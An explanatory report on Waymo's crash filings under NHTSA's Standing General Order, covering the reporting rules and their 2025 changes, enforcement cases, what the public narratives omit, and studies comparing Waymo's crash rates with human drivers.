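# Waymo's crash reports under the federal Standing General Order, and how outsiders read them

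## What must Waymo report to the federal government, and what does the public see?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars use an automated driving system (ADS), which is meant to do all the driving within set conditions. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS is Level 3 or higher. Waymo's is Level 4, which needs no human ready to take over while the car stays within its set conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, common in private cars, steers and controls speed while a human driver must keep watching the road.

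Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required Waymo and roughly a hundred other companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with either kind of system. The requirement is in Standing General Order 2021-01, which this report calls the General Order and many sources call the SGO. NHTSA has amended the order three times and publishes most of what the companies file.

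### Why NHTSA wanted the reports

Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. NHTSA treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so a fault in the code can be a defect, just as a bad brake can. To find such faults, NHTSA has to learn of crashes early, and before 2021 it often did not. Its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that its sources of timely notice were limited and varied by manufacturer. On 29 June 2021, NHTSA therefore used its power to demand reports and served the first version of the order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), on companies including Waymo.

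NHTSA said the order's aim was to check whether manufacturers were keeping their vehicles free of defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Steven Cliff, then the agency's acting head, added in its announcement that the data would help instill public confidence in federal oversight. The order was never meant to measure how often automated cars crash. NHTSA repeated this in its May 2026 notice on renewing the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), calling the order "an early-warning mechanism" and saying it had not designed the program for like-for-like scorecards. Companies do not have to report their mileage, so nobody can compute a crash rate from the reports alone.

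The General Order works fairly well for investigators hunting for defects, who want reports fast and will accept some false alarms. It works rather badly for statisticians, who want verified events, a consistent definition of what counts, and a count of miles driven.

The order also covers only crashes, so the files don't include a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anything. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate recall query into Waymo over school buses, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). When asked to add near misses to the order, NHTSA declined, saying this would increase the reporting burden.

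### Which crashes Waymo must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. This definition sets no minimum for damage, so a scratched bumper is enough. A Waymo can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes sharply and someone alleges that this contributed to a collision between two other vehicles.

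A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road in the United States and the ADS was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on during that window also counts. Without the 30-second margin, a company could leave out every crash in which the system handed control to a human just before impact. In its renewal notice, NHTSA defended the margin as an allowance for handoff time and for confusion about which mode the car is in. The margin matters mainly when Waymo has a person at the wheel, since a driverless car has no human driver to take over.

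The deadline runs from the moment the company has notice of the crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including the car's own data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The one exception is a crash the company knows of only from another company's filing, if it has nothing materially different to add. Because the company must report even unverified information, a first report may be incomplete or mistaken. Companies also have to report only the crashes they know about. This is a small limitation for an ADS fleet, whose cars tend to have many sensors and transmit data, but a large one for a manufacturer of privately owned Level 2 cars, which may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

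Waymo has five calendar days, weekends included, to file a report under Request No. 1 of the order (a five-day report) if the crash had any of these results:

- a death
- the transport of any person to a hospital for medical treatment
- a strike of a vulnerable road user, which means anyone who is not an occupant of a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists count along with pedestrians and cyclists
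- an air bag deployment
- a tow-away, a trigger that applies to ADS vehicles but not to Level 2 ones

Waymo must file a report if an air bag goes off or a car needs towing, even if it is the other driver's car.

Milder ADS crashes fall under Request No. 2, which requires a monthly report by the 15th of the following month. Waymo must report a crash if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects less, it must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. So Waymo must report even a slight scrape when its vehicle hits a parked car, but when another car scrapes a Waymo, it must report the crash only if it reasonably expects more than $1,000 in damage.

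This threshold is awkward in two ways. First, the company estimates the damage itself. NHTSA says it kept the definition of a crash broad and objective to spare companies subjective judgment calls, but the $1,000 test requires one when damage is low. Second, Request No. 2 depends on property damage and does not mention injury. Read literally, the order does not require Waymo to report a crash in which another driver bumps a Waymo, does $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck but no trip to the hospital. NHTSA's renewal notice says that crashes with an injury remain reportable, but on this reading the order does not cover all of them.

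One recent filing was close to the reporting threshold. In September 2026, a car in Atlanta hit the back of a Waymo stopped at a red light, and a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury, according to The Machine Record's repost of the report, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo filed under Request No. 2. Neither exception fits a stationary car hit from behind, so the company presumably expected more than $1,000 of damage. If the damage had been below that amount, the injury alone would not have required a report.

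If Waymo later learns something materially new about a crash in a five-day report, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month. This requirement applies to nine fields of the form, including the severity of injuries, the damage to Waymo's vehicle and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. Waymo doesn't have to update monthly reports, and it doesn't have to seek out more information for either type of report.

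### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved the filing process to a new website. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) relaxed some deadlines, and the third amendment reduced what companies must report.

| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital transport | One day, update on day 10 | One day, update on day 10 | Five days |
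| Air bag or tow-away only | One day, update on day 10 | Five days | Five days (tow-away: ADS only) |
| Vulnerable road user | Any involvement: one day | Any involvement: one day | A strike: five days |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, any damage or injury | Monthly, any damage or injury | Monthly, over $1,000 or one of two exceptions |
| Nothing new to report | Monthly filing still due | Monthly filing still due | No filing |
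| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

The rule change in the fourth row means that crash counts from before and after 16 June 2025 are not directly comparable. If another driver rolled at walking pace into a Waymo stopped at a light, scuffing the bumper but injuring no one, Waymo had to report the crash on 15 June but not a day later. When the older and newer files are combined, a fall in Waymo's monthly count could therefore reflect the new rule rather than any change in how its cars drive.

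Two smaller changes in June 2025 also affect comparisons over time. Under earlier versions of the order, a crash required a one-day report if a cyclist allegedly influenced how a car in the crash was driven, even if no vehicle touched the cyclist. Now a cyclist's involvement triggers a one-day report only if a vehicle strikes the cyclist. Earlier versions also required a report from each company with a stake in the vehicle, so one crash of a Waymo-equipped Jaguar could in principle produce reports from both Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover. Now one report usually suffices. All versions covered deaths, hospital transports and air bag deployments, so counts limited to those crashes can be compared before and after June 2025 if duplicates are removed.

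NHTSA gave two reasons for the cut. In a statement quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, presented the cut as a way for the industry to "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". Simshauser, who signed the amendment, had appeared on the 2021 and 2023 service lists as general counsel of Motional, a self-driving company. In the renewal notice, NHTSA gave a more technical reason. After thousands of reports, it had concluded that fender benders seldom led to anything it could act on, and it wanted to filter out the many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one.

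That is a fair argument for an agency looking for defects, but when a robotaxi stops in odd places, or brakes harder than the driver behind expects, the main sign will be other vehicles hitting it, often not very hard. NHTSA concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still. It relies on more severe crashes, which must still be reported, and on consumer complaints and press coverage to reveal such a pattern. These may do so, but probably later than a run of minor crash reports would have.

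NHTSA estimates that companies will file about 2,810 five-day reports and 2,615 monthly reports on ADS crashes each year, and that each report will take about two hours. It estimates the total burden, including Level 2 reports, at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

### What NHTSA publishes

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheet files, which it updates monthly. It keeps separate files for ADS crashes, Level 2 crashes and crashes where the company did not report which type of system was on. The current files begin on 16 June 2025, and older reports are in a separate archive. Each row gives the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash, the road conditions, what the vehicle collided with and the narrative. NHTSA publishes the entries as the companies submitted them, except for a few fields it generates and the material it withholds.

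Each row in the file is a report, and one crash can have several reports. When Waymo updates a report, the new version keeps the same Report ID but gets a new version number, and the old version stays in the file. To count crashes, a reader has to keep only the latest version of each report and then merge reports that share a Same Incident ID, which NHTSA uses to link reports of the same crash. The count may still be wrong, because NHTSA warns that this ID may be missing or incorrect where a company left out or mistyped information such as the vehicle identification number.

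Before publishing the reports, NHTSA removes personal data. It withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and shortens dates to the month and year. In the Atlanta narrative, blanks replace the day and the street names, but the city and the time, 3:46 a.m., remain. An outsider could use the city, month and time to look for a matching police report.

Commercial secrecy has narrower limits. A company may ask NHTSA to treat only three fields as confidential business information:

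- the name or version of the automation system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed the system
- the narrative

To hide any of the narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA's chief counsel a separate request with supporting reasons, not just tick a box. NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims narrow, but it keeps the material secret until the chief counsel rules. In practice, a company can blank out its account of a crash when it files the report, as Tesla has done.

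### Enforcement

A company that files late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel the company to respond. NHTSA looks for omissions by comparing the filings with police reports, press reports and consumer complaints. Some commenters on the 2026 renewal wanted every report independently verified. NHTSA refused because checking first would delay news of a crash.

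The best-known case involves Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the victim while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging, the most important fact of the crash, out of its reports to NHTSA, and nothing in the form would have revealed the omission. In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, about 1% of the maximum penalty at the time.

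In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes they described. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The reporting deadline starts when a company receives notice of a crash, so a long gap between crash and report does not prove a violation, and NHTSA has to establish when Tesla knew.

### The order's present status

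NHTSA issued the third amendment on 24 April 2025 for three years, so the reporting duty runs until April 2028. The duty also depends on the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from the public, and nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB last approved the collection on 6 March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for comments on a renewal in March 2026 and received fourteen, most of them supportive. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from the consumer group Consumer Reports, called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety mandate. In the notice scheduled for 26 May 2026, NHTSA left the order unchanged and opened a final 30-day period for comments to OMB. Waymo was still filing under the order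 in September.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation (Regulation Identifier Number 2127-AM63), but as of May 2026 it had not published a proposal. The rulemaking would let the public comment on the order's scope, which NHTSA declined to reopen when it renewed the order. The agency has said that it will also reconsider the 30-second rule during the rulemaking.

This rulemaking is easy to confuse with another, RIN 2127-AM99, which concerns how automated vehicles should behave on the road and how to test them. In a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal carried in July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said officials aim to finish AM99 before President Trump's term ends. OMB's entry for AM99 includes a plan to identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes, which NHTSA did not design the General Order to do.

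## What do Waymo's filings show, and what do they leave out?

Report 30270-13957 is a fairly ordinary Waymo filing, and it gives a good idea of what readers can learn from the public file. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13957* (2026) reproduces both the narrative and the other fields of the form.

One afternoon in February 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco was waiting to turn left with its signal on. The light turned green, and the Waymo moved forward, then stopped again to yield to oncoming traffic. A passenger car that had stopped behind it drove forward and hit its rear. The automated driving system was on, the Waymo had no driver, and its passenger alleged a minor injury.

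The published narrative has six blanks, one in place of the day and five in place of street names. NHTSA, not Waymo, probably made these redactions to remove personal data. Waymo offers a download that includes the day and location of crashes and uses the federal report numbers, so a reader can look up much of what the blanks hide. Waymo also didn't redact any of the three fields for which it could have claimed commercial secrecy, including the software version.

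Waymo filed under Request No. 1, the five-day category, and gave the towing of one vehicle as its reason. Other fields on the form show that the towed vehicle was the Waymo, not the car that hit it. No air bag went off, and nobody went to hospital. If the Waymo had driven away, the company would have had to file a monthly report at most, and only if it expected more than $1,000 of damage. Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage, so the tow is weak evidence of a severe crash.

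The report leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the crash. "Both vehicles sustained damage" could describe a scratch or a crushed trunk. Waymo does not give the other car's speed, or say how far its own car had moved after the light changed or how sharply it stopped. These details matter because a driver who sees a green light and the car ahead pulling away will tend to pull away too. A reader can tell which car ran into which, but not whether the Waymo did anything to surprise the driver behind.

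### How many crashes, and how serious

Counts of Waymo's crashes depend on which crashes are excluded. Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 between June 2025 and April 2026. It includes only crashes that happened in four metropolitan areas and whose filings listed the ADS as verified engaged. Reyes Law's *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, a law firm's page, gives 1,434 crashes for all companies from June 2025 to July 2026, with duplicates removed. If both counts are right, Waymo accounts for at least 45% of recent ADS crashes, and probably much more, since the 648 covers three fewer months and only some of Waymo's cities.

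Many of these crashes are very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. The estimate relies on Waymo's own sensors and excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The most recent injury figures also come from Waymo's safety web page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo lists 79 crashes in which any vehicle's air bag went off. Its published rates and percentages imply about 180 crashes with a reported injury and three with a serious injury or death. The injury crashes include seven with pedestrians, nine with cyclists, eight with motorcyclists, and 88 in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of another, by far the largest group.

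The federal file contains more crashes than Waymo's page, which covers only surface streets and leaves out crashes in which nothing touched Waymo's car or the car was parked in a proper space. Waymo leaves out those last two groups to match police data on human drivers, which omit such vehicles too. The page's totals therefore don't include every injury crash Waymo has reported.

The journalist Kai Williams went through the filings for *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published in Understanding AI. Williams found 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an air bag between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026, when Waymo likely drove more than 100 million miles. In one of them, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the pickup complained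 of back pain but declined to go to hospital. So a violent crash can be recorded as a minor-injury crash, and the main impact can be between two other vehicles.

The reverse also happens, because companies enter on the form the highest injury severity anyone has alleged. In May 2024, a car hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway while a test driver sat at the wheel. Waymo first listed the severity as unknown, then changed it to serious after receiving notice of an injury claim. The California Highway Patrol described the injuries as mild to moderate, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*.

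Waymo requests the police report for each crash and counts the crash as serious only if an officer found an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report doesn't arrive in time, Waymo marks the crash as unknown, so the count of three could rise. The federal form records only the worst injury in each crash, so the file doesn't show how many people were hurt. Its severity categories do separate injuries with hospitalization from those without.

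### The fatal crashes

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo.

In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit an empty, stationary Waymo in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. The tracker wrongly counts this as Waymo's only fatal crash of 2025, which is a reason to be careful with unofficial tallies.

The other fatal crash that year involved a motorcycle and happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September. In the filing, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*, Waymo says its car was slowing in the rightmost lane at 1:21 a.m. with its turn signal on, preparing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian crossing the entrance. The form lists the car's speed as 8 mph. If Waymo's account is accurate, the car was driving quite normally.

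Police said a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

### Who hit whom

NHTSA staff have done the broadest analysis of how these crashes happen. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the ADS had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Analysts read the narratives and coded fields and gave each crash a type. All but 56 of the crashes involved light vehicles (cars rather than trucks or shuttles), and four types made up most of the light-vehicle crashes.

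| Type of crash | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 446 | The other vehicle hit the automated one in 97% |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction | 303 | The other vehicle hit the automated one in 94% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 287 | Another vehicle or object backed into the automated one in 67% |
| Forward impact, one driver | 144 | The automated vehicle hit an object in 77%, a pedestrian or animal in 15% and a parked vehicle in 8% |

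The 97% is high because an average car should be in front in about half of its two-car rear-end crashes. Automated vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead only 12 times in the sample, and in six of those crashes a safety driver had deliberately switched the ADS off.

In about 60% of the crashes with the ADS engaged, the automated vehicle had stopped. Among driverless cars hit from behind, Wiacek found that 78% had stopped and only 9% were slowing down. These figures can't settle whether robotaxis get hit because they brake abruptly, a common suspicion, though they seem to suggest otherwise. A car counts as stopped whether it braked hard and came to rest a moment before the impact or had waited a full minute at a red light. The San Francisco Waymo had also stopped, shortly after setting off.

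Where a car stops also matters. In 24% of the cases where another vehicle sideswiped a driverless car, the driverless car was picking up a passenger. Some of these cars may have stopped in a suitable place and others may have been blocking a lane, but the analysis doesn't separate them.

These figures cover every company that filed, not just Waymo. They describe Waymo more closely in the later years, when more of the crashes involved driverless cars and fewer involved cars with safety drivers. Driverless cars accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021, 70% in 2023 and 89% in the first half of 2025. Cruise had been the other large driverless operator, but it recalled its software in November 2023 and has since gone out of business, as Newsday reported. Jang found that Waymo accounted for 79% of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, even with Cruise included.

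Companies fill in the form differently, which affects any attempt to repeat that count. For a car with nobody on board to drive, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" alone finds 456 crashes in those four years, all but one of them Waymo's.

### What the narratives omit

Waymo's narratives follow a formula, and a serious crash gets almost the same closing sentences as the bump in San Francisco. In September 2026, an SUV moving at high speed in Los Angeles crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic, hit a Waymo head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV driver went to hospital with alleged serious injuries. In the version on The Machine Record, Waymo again reports that the vehicles "sustained damage", this time along with the streetlight, and again gives the request under which it is filing.

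Jang tested how much readers miss by relying on such narratives, using reports from all operators. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each narrative without the form's other fields and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Jang instructed it to answer yes if the narrative mentioned an injury, an air bag deployment or police attendance. If it answered no for a crash whose form recorded one of these, either the narrative had left that out or the model had made a mistake.

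When the model answered wrongly, Waymo's narrative had nearly always left out the relevant fact. The form listed a police agency for 512 crashes, and in 237 of them (46%) the model answered no because the narrative never mentioned the police. The same thing happened with 20 of 112 air bag deployments and 18 of 241 injuries. The true rate of omission must be at least this high and may be higher, because the test would miss some omissions. For example, if a narrative left out the police but mentioned an injury, the model would still have answered yes.

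Waymo disclosed the omitted facts elsewhere in the same report, so it didn't conceal them. But anyone who reads only the narratives will think many crashes were milder than they were.

The result of Jang's other check is more troubling, though also harder to interpret. The model had to classify whether the automated vehicle had struck the other one, based on the geometry of the contact and not on fault. Judging by the contact areas recorded on the form, the automated vehicle struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang's explanation is that the companies' wording led the model to classify their vehicles as the ones struck, despite instructions to use only the contact.

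That may well be right, but contact areas can also mislead. If a car reverses into a stopped Waymo, the Waymo's front is damaged, just as it would be if the Waymo had driven into the car. Some of the 19 disagreements could be cases like this. The problem affects Wiacek's rear-end figures less, because the analysts had the coded fields as well as the narratives, and it is usually clear which car was in front.

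### Events without a crash

Even a careful reader of the filings won't find events that the General Order doesn't cover. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Delaying an ambulance could do more harm than hundreds of scraped bumpers, but Hawkins (2026) notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that incidents like this rarely appear in the federal data.

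The school bus cases show how this affects NHTSA's work. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo that drove around a school bus, passing its extended stop arm on one side and coming near children who were getting off on the other. NHTSA had no file of similar reports to consult, so it inferred from what it had learned from Waymo and from the fleet's mileage, by then about two million miles a week, that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

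Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to fix the problem, but according to Hawkins, more incidents became known afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened an inquiry into school bus incidents in Austin. NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 also concerned school buses.

### How NHTSA has used the filings

The filings have helped NHTSA look for defects, as it intended. On 13 May 2024, the agency opened *Investigation PE24016* (2024) into 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, involving Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. Waymos had driven into gates, chains and parked vehicles, and some had apparently disobeyed traffic controls. The opening document lists 18 of Waymo's reports under the General Order by number. NHTSA had to rely on publicly available accounts for events without a collision, such as driving in the opposing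 lane or entering a construction zone.

In some of these incidents, a test driver was on board and the ADS disengaged just before the crash. The 30-second margin is meant to include such cases.

Waymo reported 16 collisions with chains, gates and other barriers from 2022 to late 2024, none of which injured anyone, according to Just Auto. Most were trivial individually, but together they pointed to a weakness in the software. NHTSA said some of the objects were ones "that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", in a passage quoted by EVMagz. A pattern like this should still be visible after the June 2025 amendment, which kept even minor collisions with objects reportable.

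NHTSA had found 367 reports by the time it closed the investigation in July 2025, according to CarComplaints in *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Of these, 109 involved crashes, and one involved an injury. The other 258 reports, more than two-thirds of the total, did not involve a crash. The filings had given NHTSA good reason to investigate, but most of what it found were incidents without a crash, which the order does not collect.

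NHTSA took no further action, citing two recalls and its analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 to improve how they detect and avoid chains, gates and similar barriers. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) summed up the result as a finding of no systemic safety violations, which is a generous reading given that Waymo had recalled its software twice before the case closed.

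A later investigation began after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The car had been travelling at about 17 mph and, by Waymo's account, had braked to about 6 mph before the impact. The child reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and cites one report under the General Order. NHTSA received that report on 28 January, five days after the crash, but Waymo had already told the agency about the crash on the day it happened.

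## Do the filings show that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers?

Waymo crashes less often than human drivers if its filings are limited to crashes that an ordinary driver might have reported. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo reported 372 public-road crashes of driverless cars over about 50 million miles. Researchers kept 64 of them, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. Counting all 372 gives Waymo a higher rate than human drivers, roughly 7.4 per million miles, but until June 2025 it had to report almost any contact, however slight, while more than half of all human crashes are never reported to the police.

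The 7.4 is the result of a simple division, done here for illustration. The other figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund.

The 50 million miles come from Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so outside studies of Waymo rely on the company's own count. Other companies do not publish theirs, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, complained that researchers studying Tesla also lack independent data and have to use whatever figures the manufacturer chooses to release. But an error in Waymo's mileage would overturn the IIHS result only if the company had actually driven fewer than 16 million miles.

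### From 372 crashes to 64

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records that all companies had filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing updates and duplicate filings left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving it, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had narratives with too little detail to judge, which left 736 incidents.

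For each of these, the authors asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They accepted an answer if two of the three authors agreed, and settled the rest by discussion. They always counted a crash as reportable if an air bag deployed, but generally not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene.

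The authors could also code a crash as "maybe" reportable, and they counted every maybe as reportable. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 39 were maybes, and without them its rate would be 88% below the human rate. The authors admit that the coding is subjective, and the narratives often omit details needed to code a crash. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the authors had missed about 140 reportable crashes.

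One of the paper's checks supports its method less than the paper claims. The federal form mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the paper judged not reportable, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the reportable ones. The paper concludes that its method, if anything, overstates how many crashes reach the police. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 it counted as reportable or maybe. Police may well be more likely to come to a crash involving a robotaxi than one involving a private car, so 180 is probably too high for a fair comparison. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, about 83 would count instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would still be 59% below the human rate.

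The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 60% to 75%. It allows for chance but not for coding errors. The results by city vary more:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
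| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result rests on only two crashes, so it is very weak evidence. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the small reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove roughly within the city itself. Waymo's mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%.

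Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, but that comparison is less reliable. It is based on 14 crashes, with seven more of unknown severity. The authors also judged 31 of the 56 minor-injury crashes across all companies not reportable, whereas a police officer who hears a complaint of pain can record it as a possible injury. Some injuries that would count for a human driver may therefore have been excluded.

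In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was therefore not above the human one, even if robotaxis sometimes get hit because they brake abruptly, as some people suspect. Collisions with cyclists were the exception to the general pattern, with a rate 19% above the human one, but there were only three.

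Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo's technology and locations at the time. They also found odd jumps in the official 2024 mileage for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco, possibly a data error, but their checks suggested the jumps made little difference. IIHS president David Harkey likewise called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

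### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers handle the reporting mismatch differently. They either raise the human figure to allow for unreported crashes or look only at outcomes severe enough that most get reported. In the first of these comparisons, Kusano (2023) and six coauthors found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million driverless miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. Kusano (2025) and five coauthors extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo uses the same methods for the 271.3 million miles on its data page:

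| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Only the first row includes a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities.

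How the human benchmark accounts for location matters much more. Waymo takes its human data from the counties where it operates and gives extra weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. For San Francisco, this gives a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used a wider area without this weighting and got 1.27.

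The weighting makes sense, because a car that drives mostly downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But it makes the exact size of Waymo's advantage depend heavily on a benchmark that Waymo built. A harsh test compares Waymo's latest injury rate, 0.67, with the uncorrected IIHS figure for all its cities, 1.49, and Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The true reduction is probably larger, because Waymo's rate includes every alleged injury, while the IIHS figure includes only injuries reported to the police.

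Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whose comment Waymo published with an earlier update, called the intersection results "particularly positive" and said the fleet was driving enough miles to compare crash rates directly.

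### What the mix of crashes shows

Jang avoids the mileage problem by comparing what kinds of crashes happen rather than how often they happen. The data on human drivers come from NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. To deal with the reporting mismatch, Jang tried several definitions of a reportable crash and kept only the differences that appeared under all of them.

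Two crash types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, almost all of which are Waymo's, than of human crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was between 9% and 32% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 16% and 42%. In rear-end crashes, the automated car struck another vehicle 0.11 times for each time another vehicle struck it, compared with a ratio of one for human drivers.

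These shares can't show that Waymo crashes less often. A fleet that other drivers often hit from behind would also have a low share of left-turn crashes, because the shares have to add up to 100%. The IIHS and Waymo rates make that explanation unlikely, since both also show fewer rear-end hits per mile. The single-vehicle finding is more reliable than the left-turn finding because Jang could check the language model's coding of single-vehicle crashes against the federal form, but not its coding of turns.

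Jang also measured two biases in the federal data, with opposite effects. One makes robotaxis look safer than they are, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. Among the driverless crashes with someone in the automated car, 44% involved an injury. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

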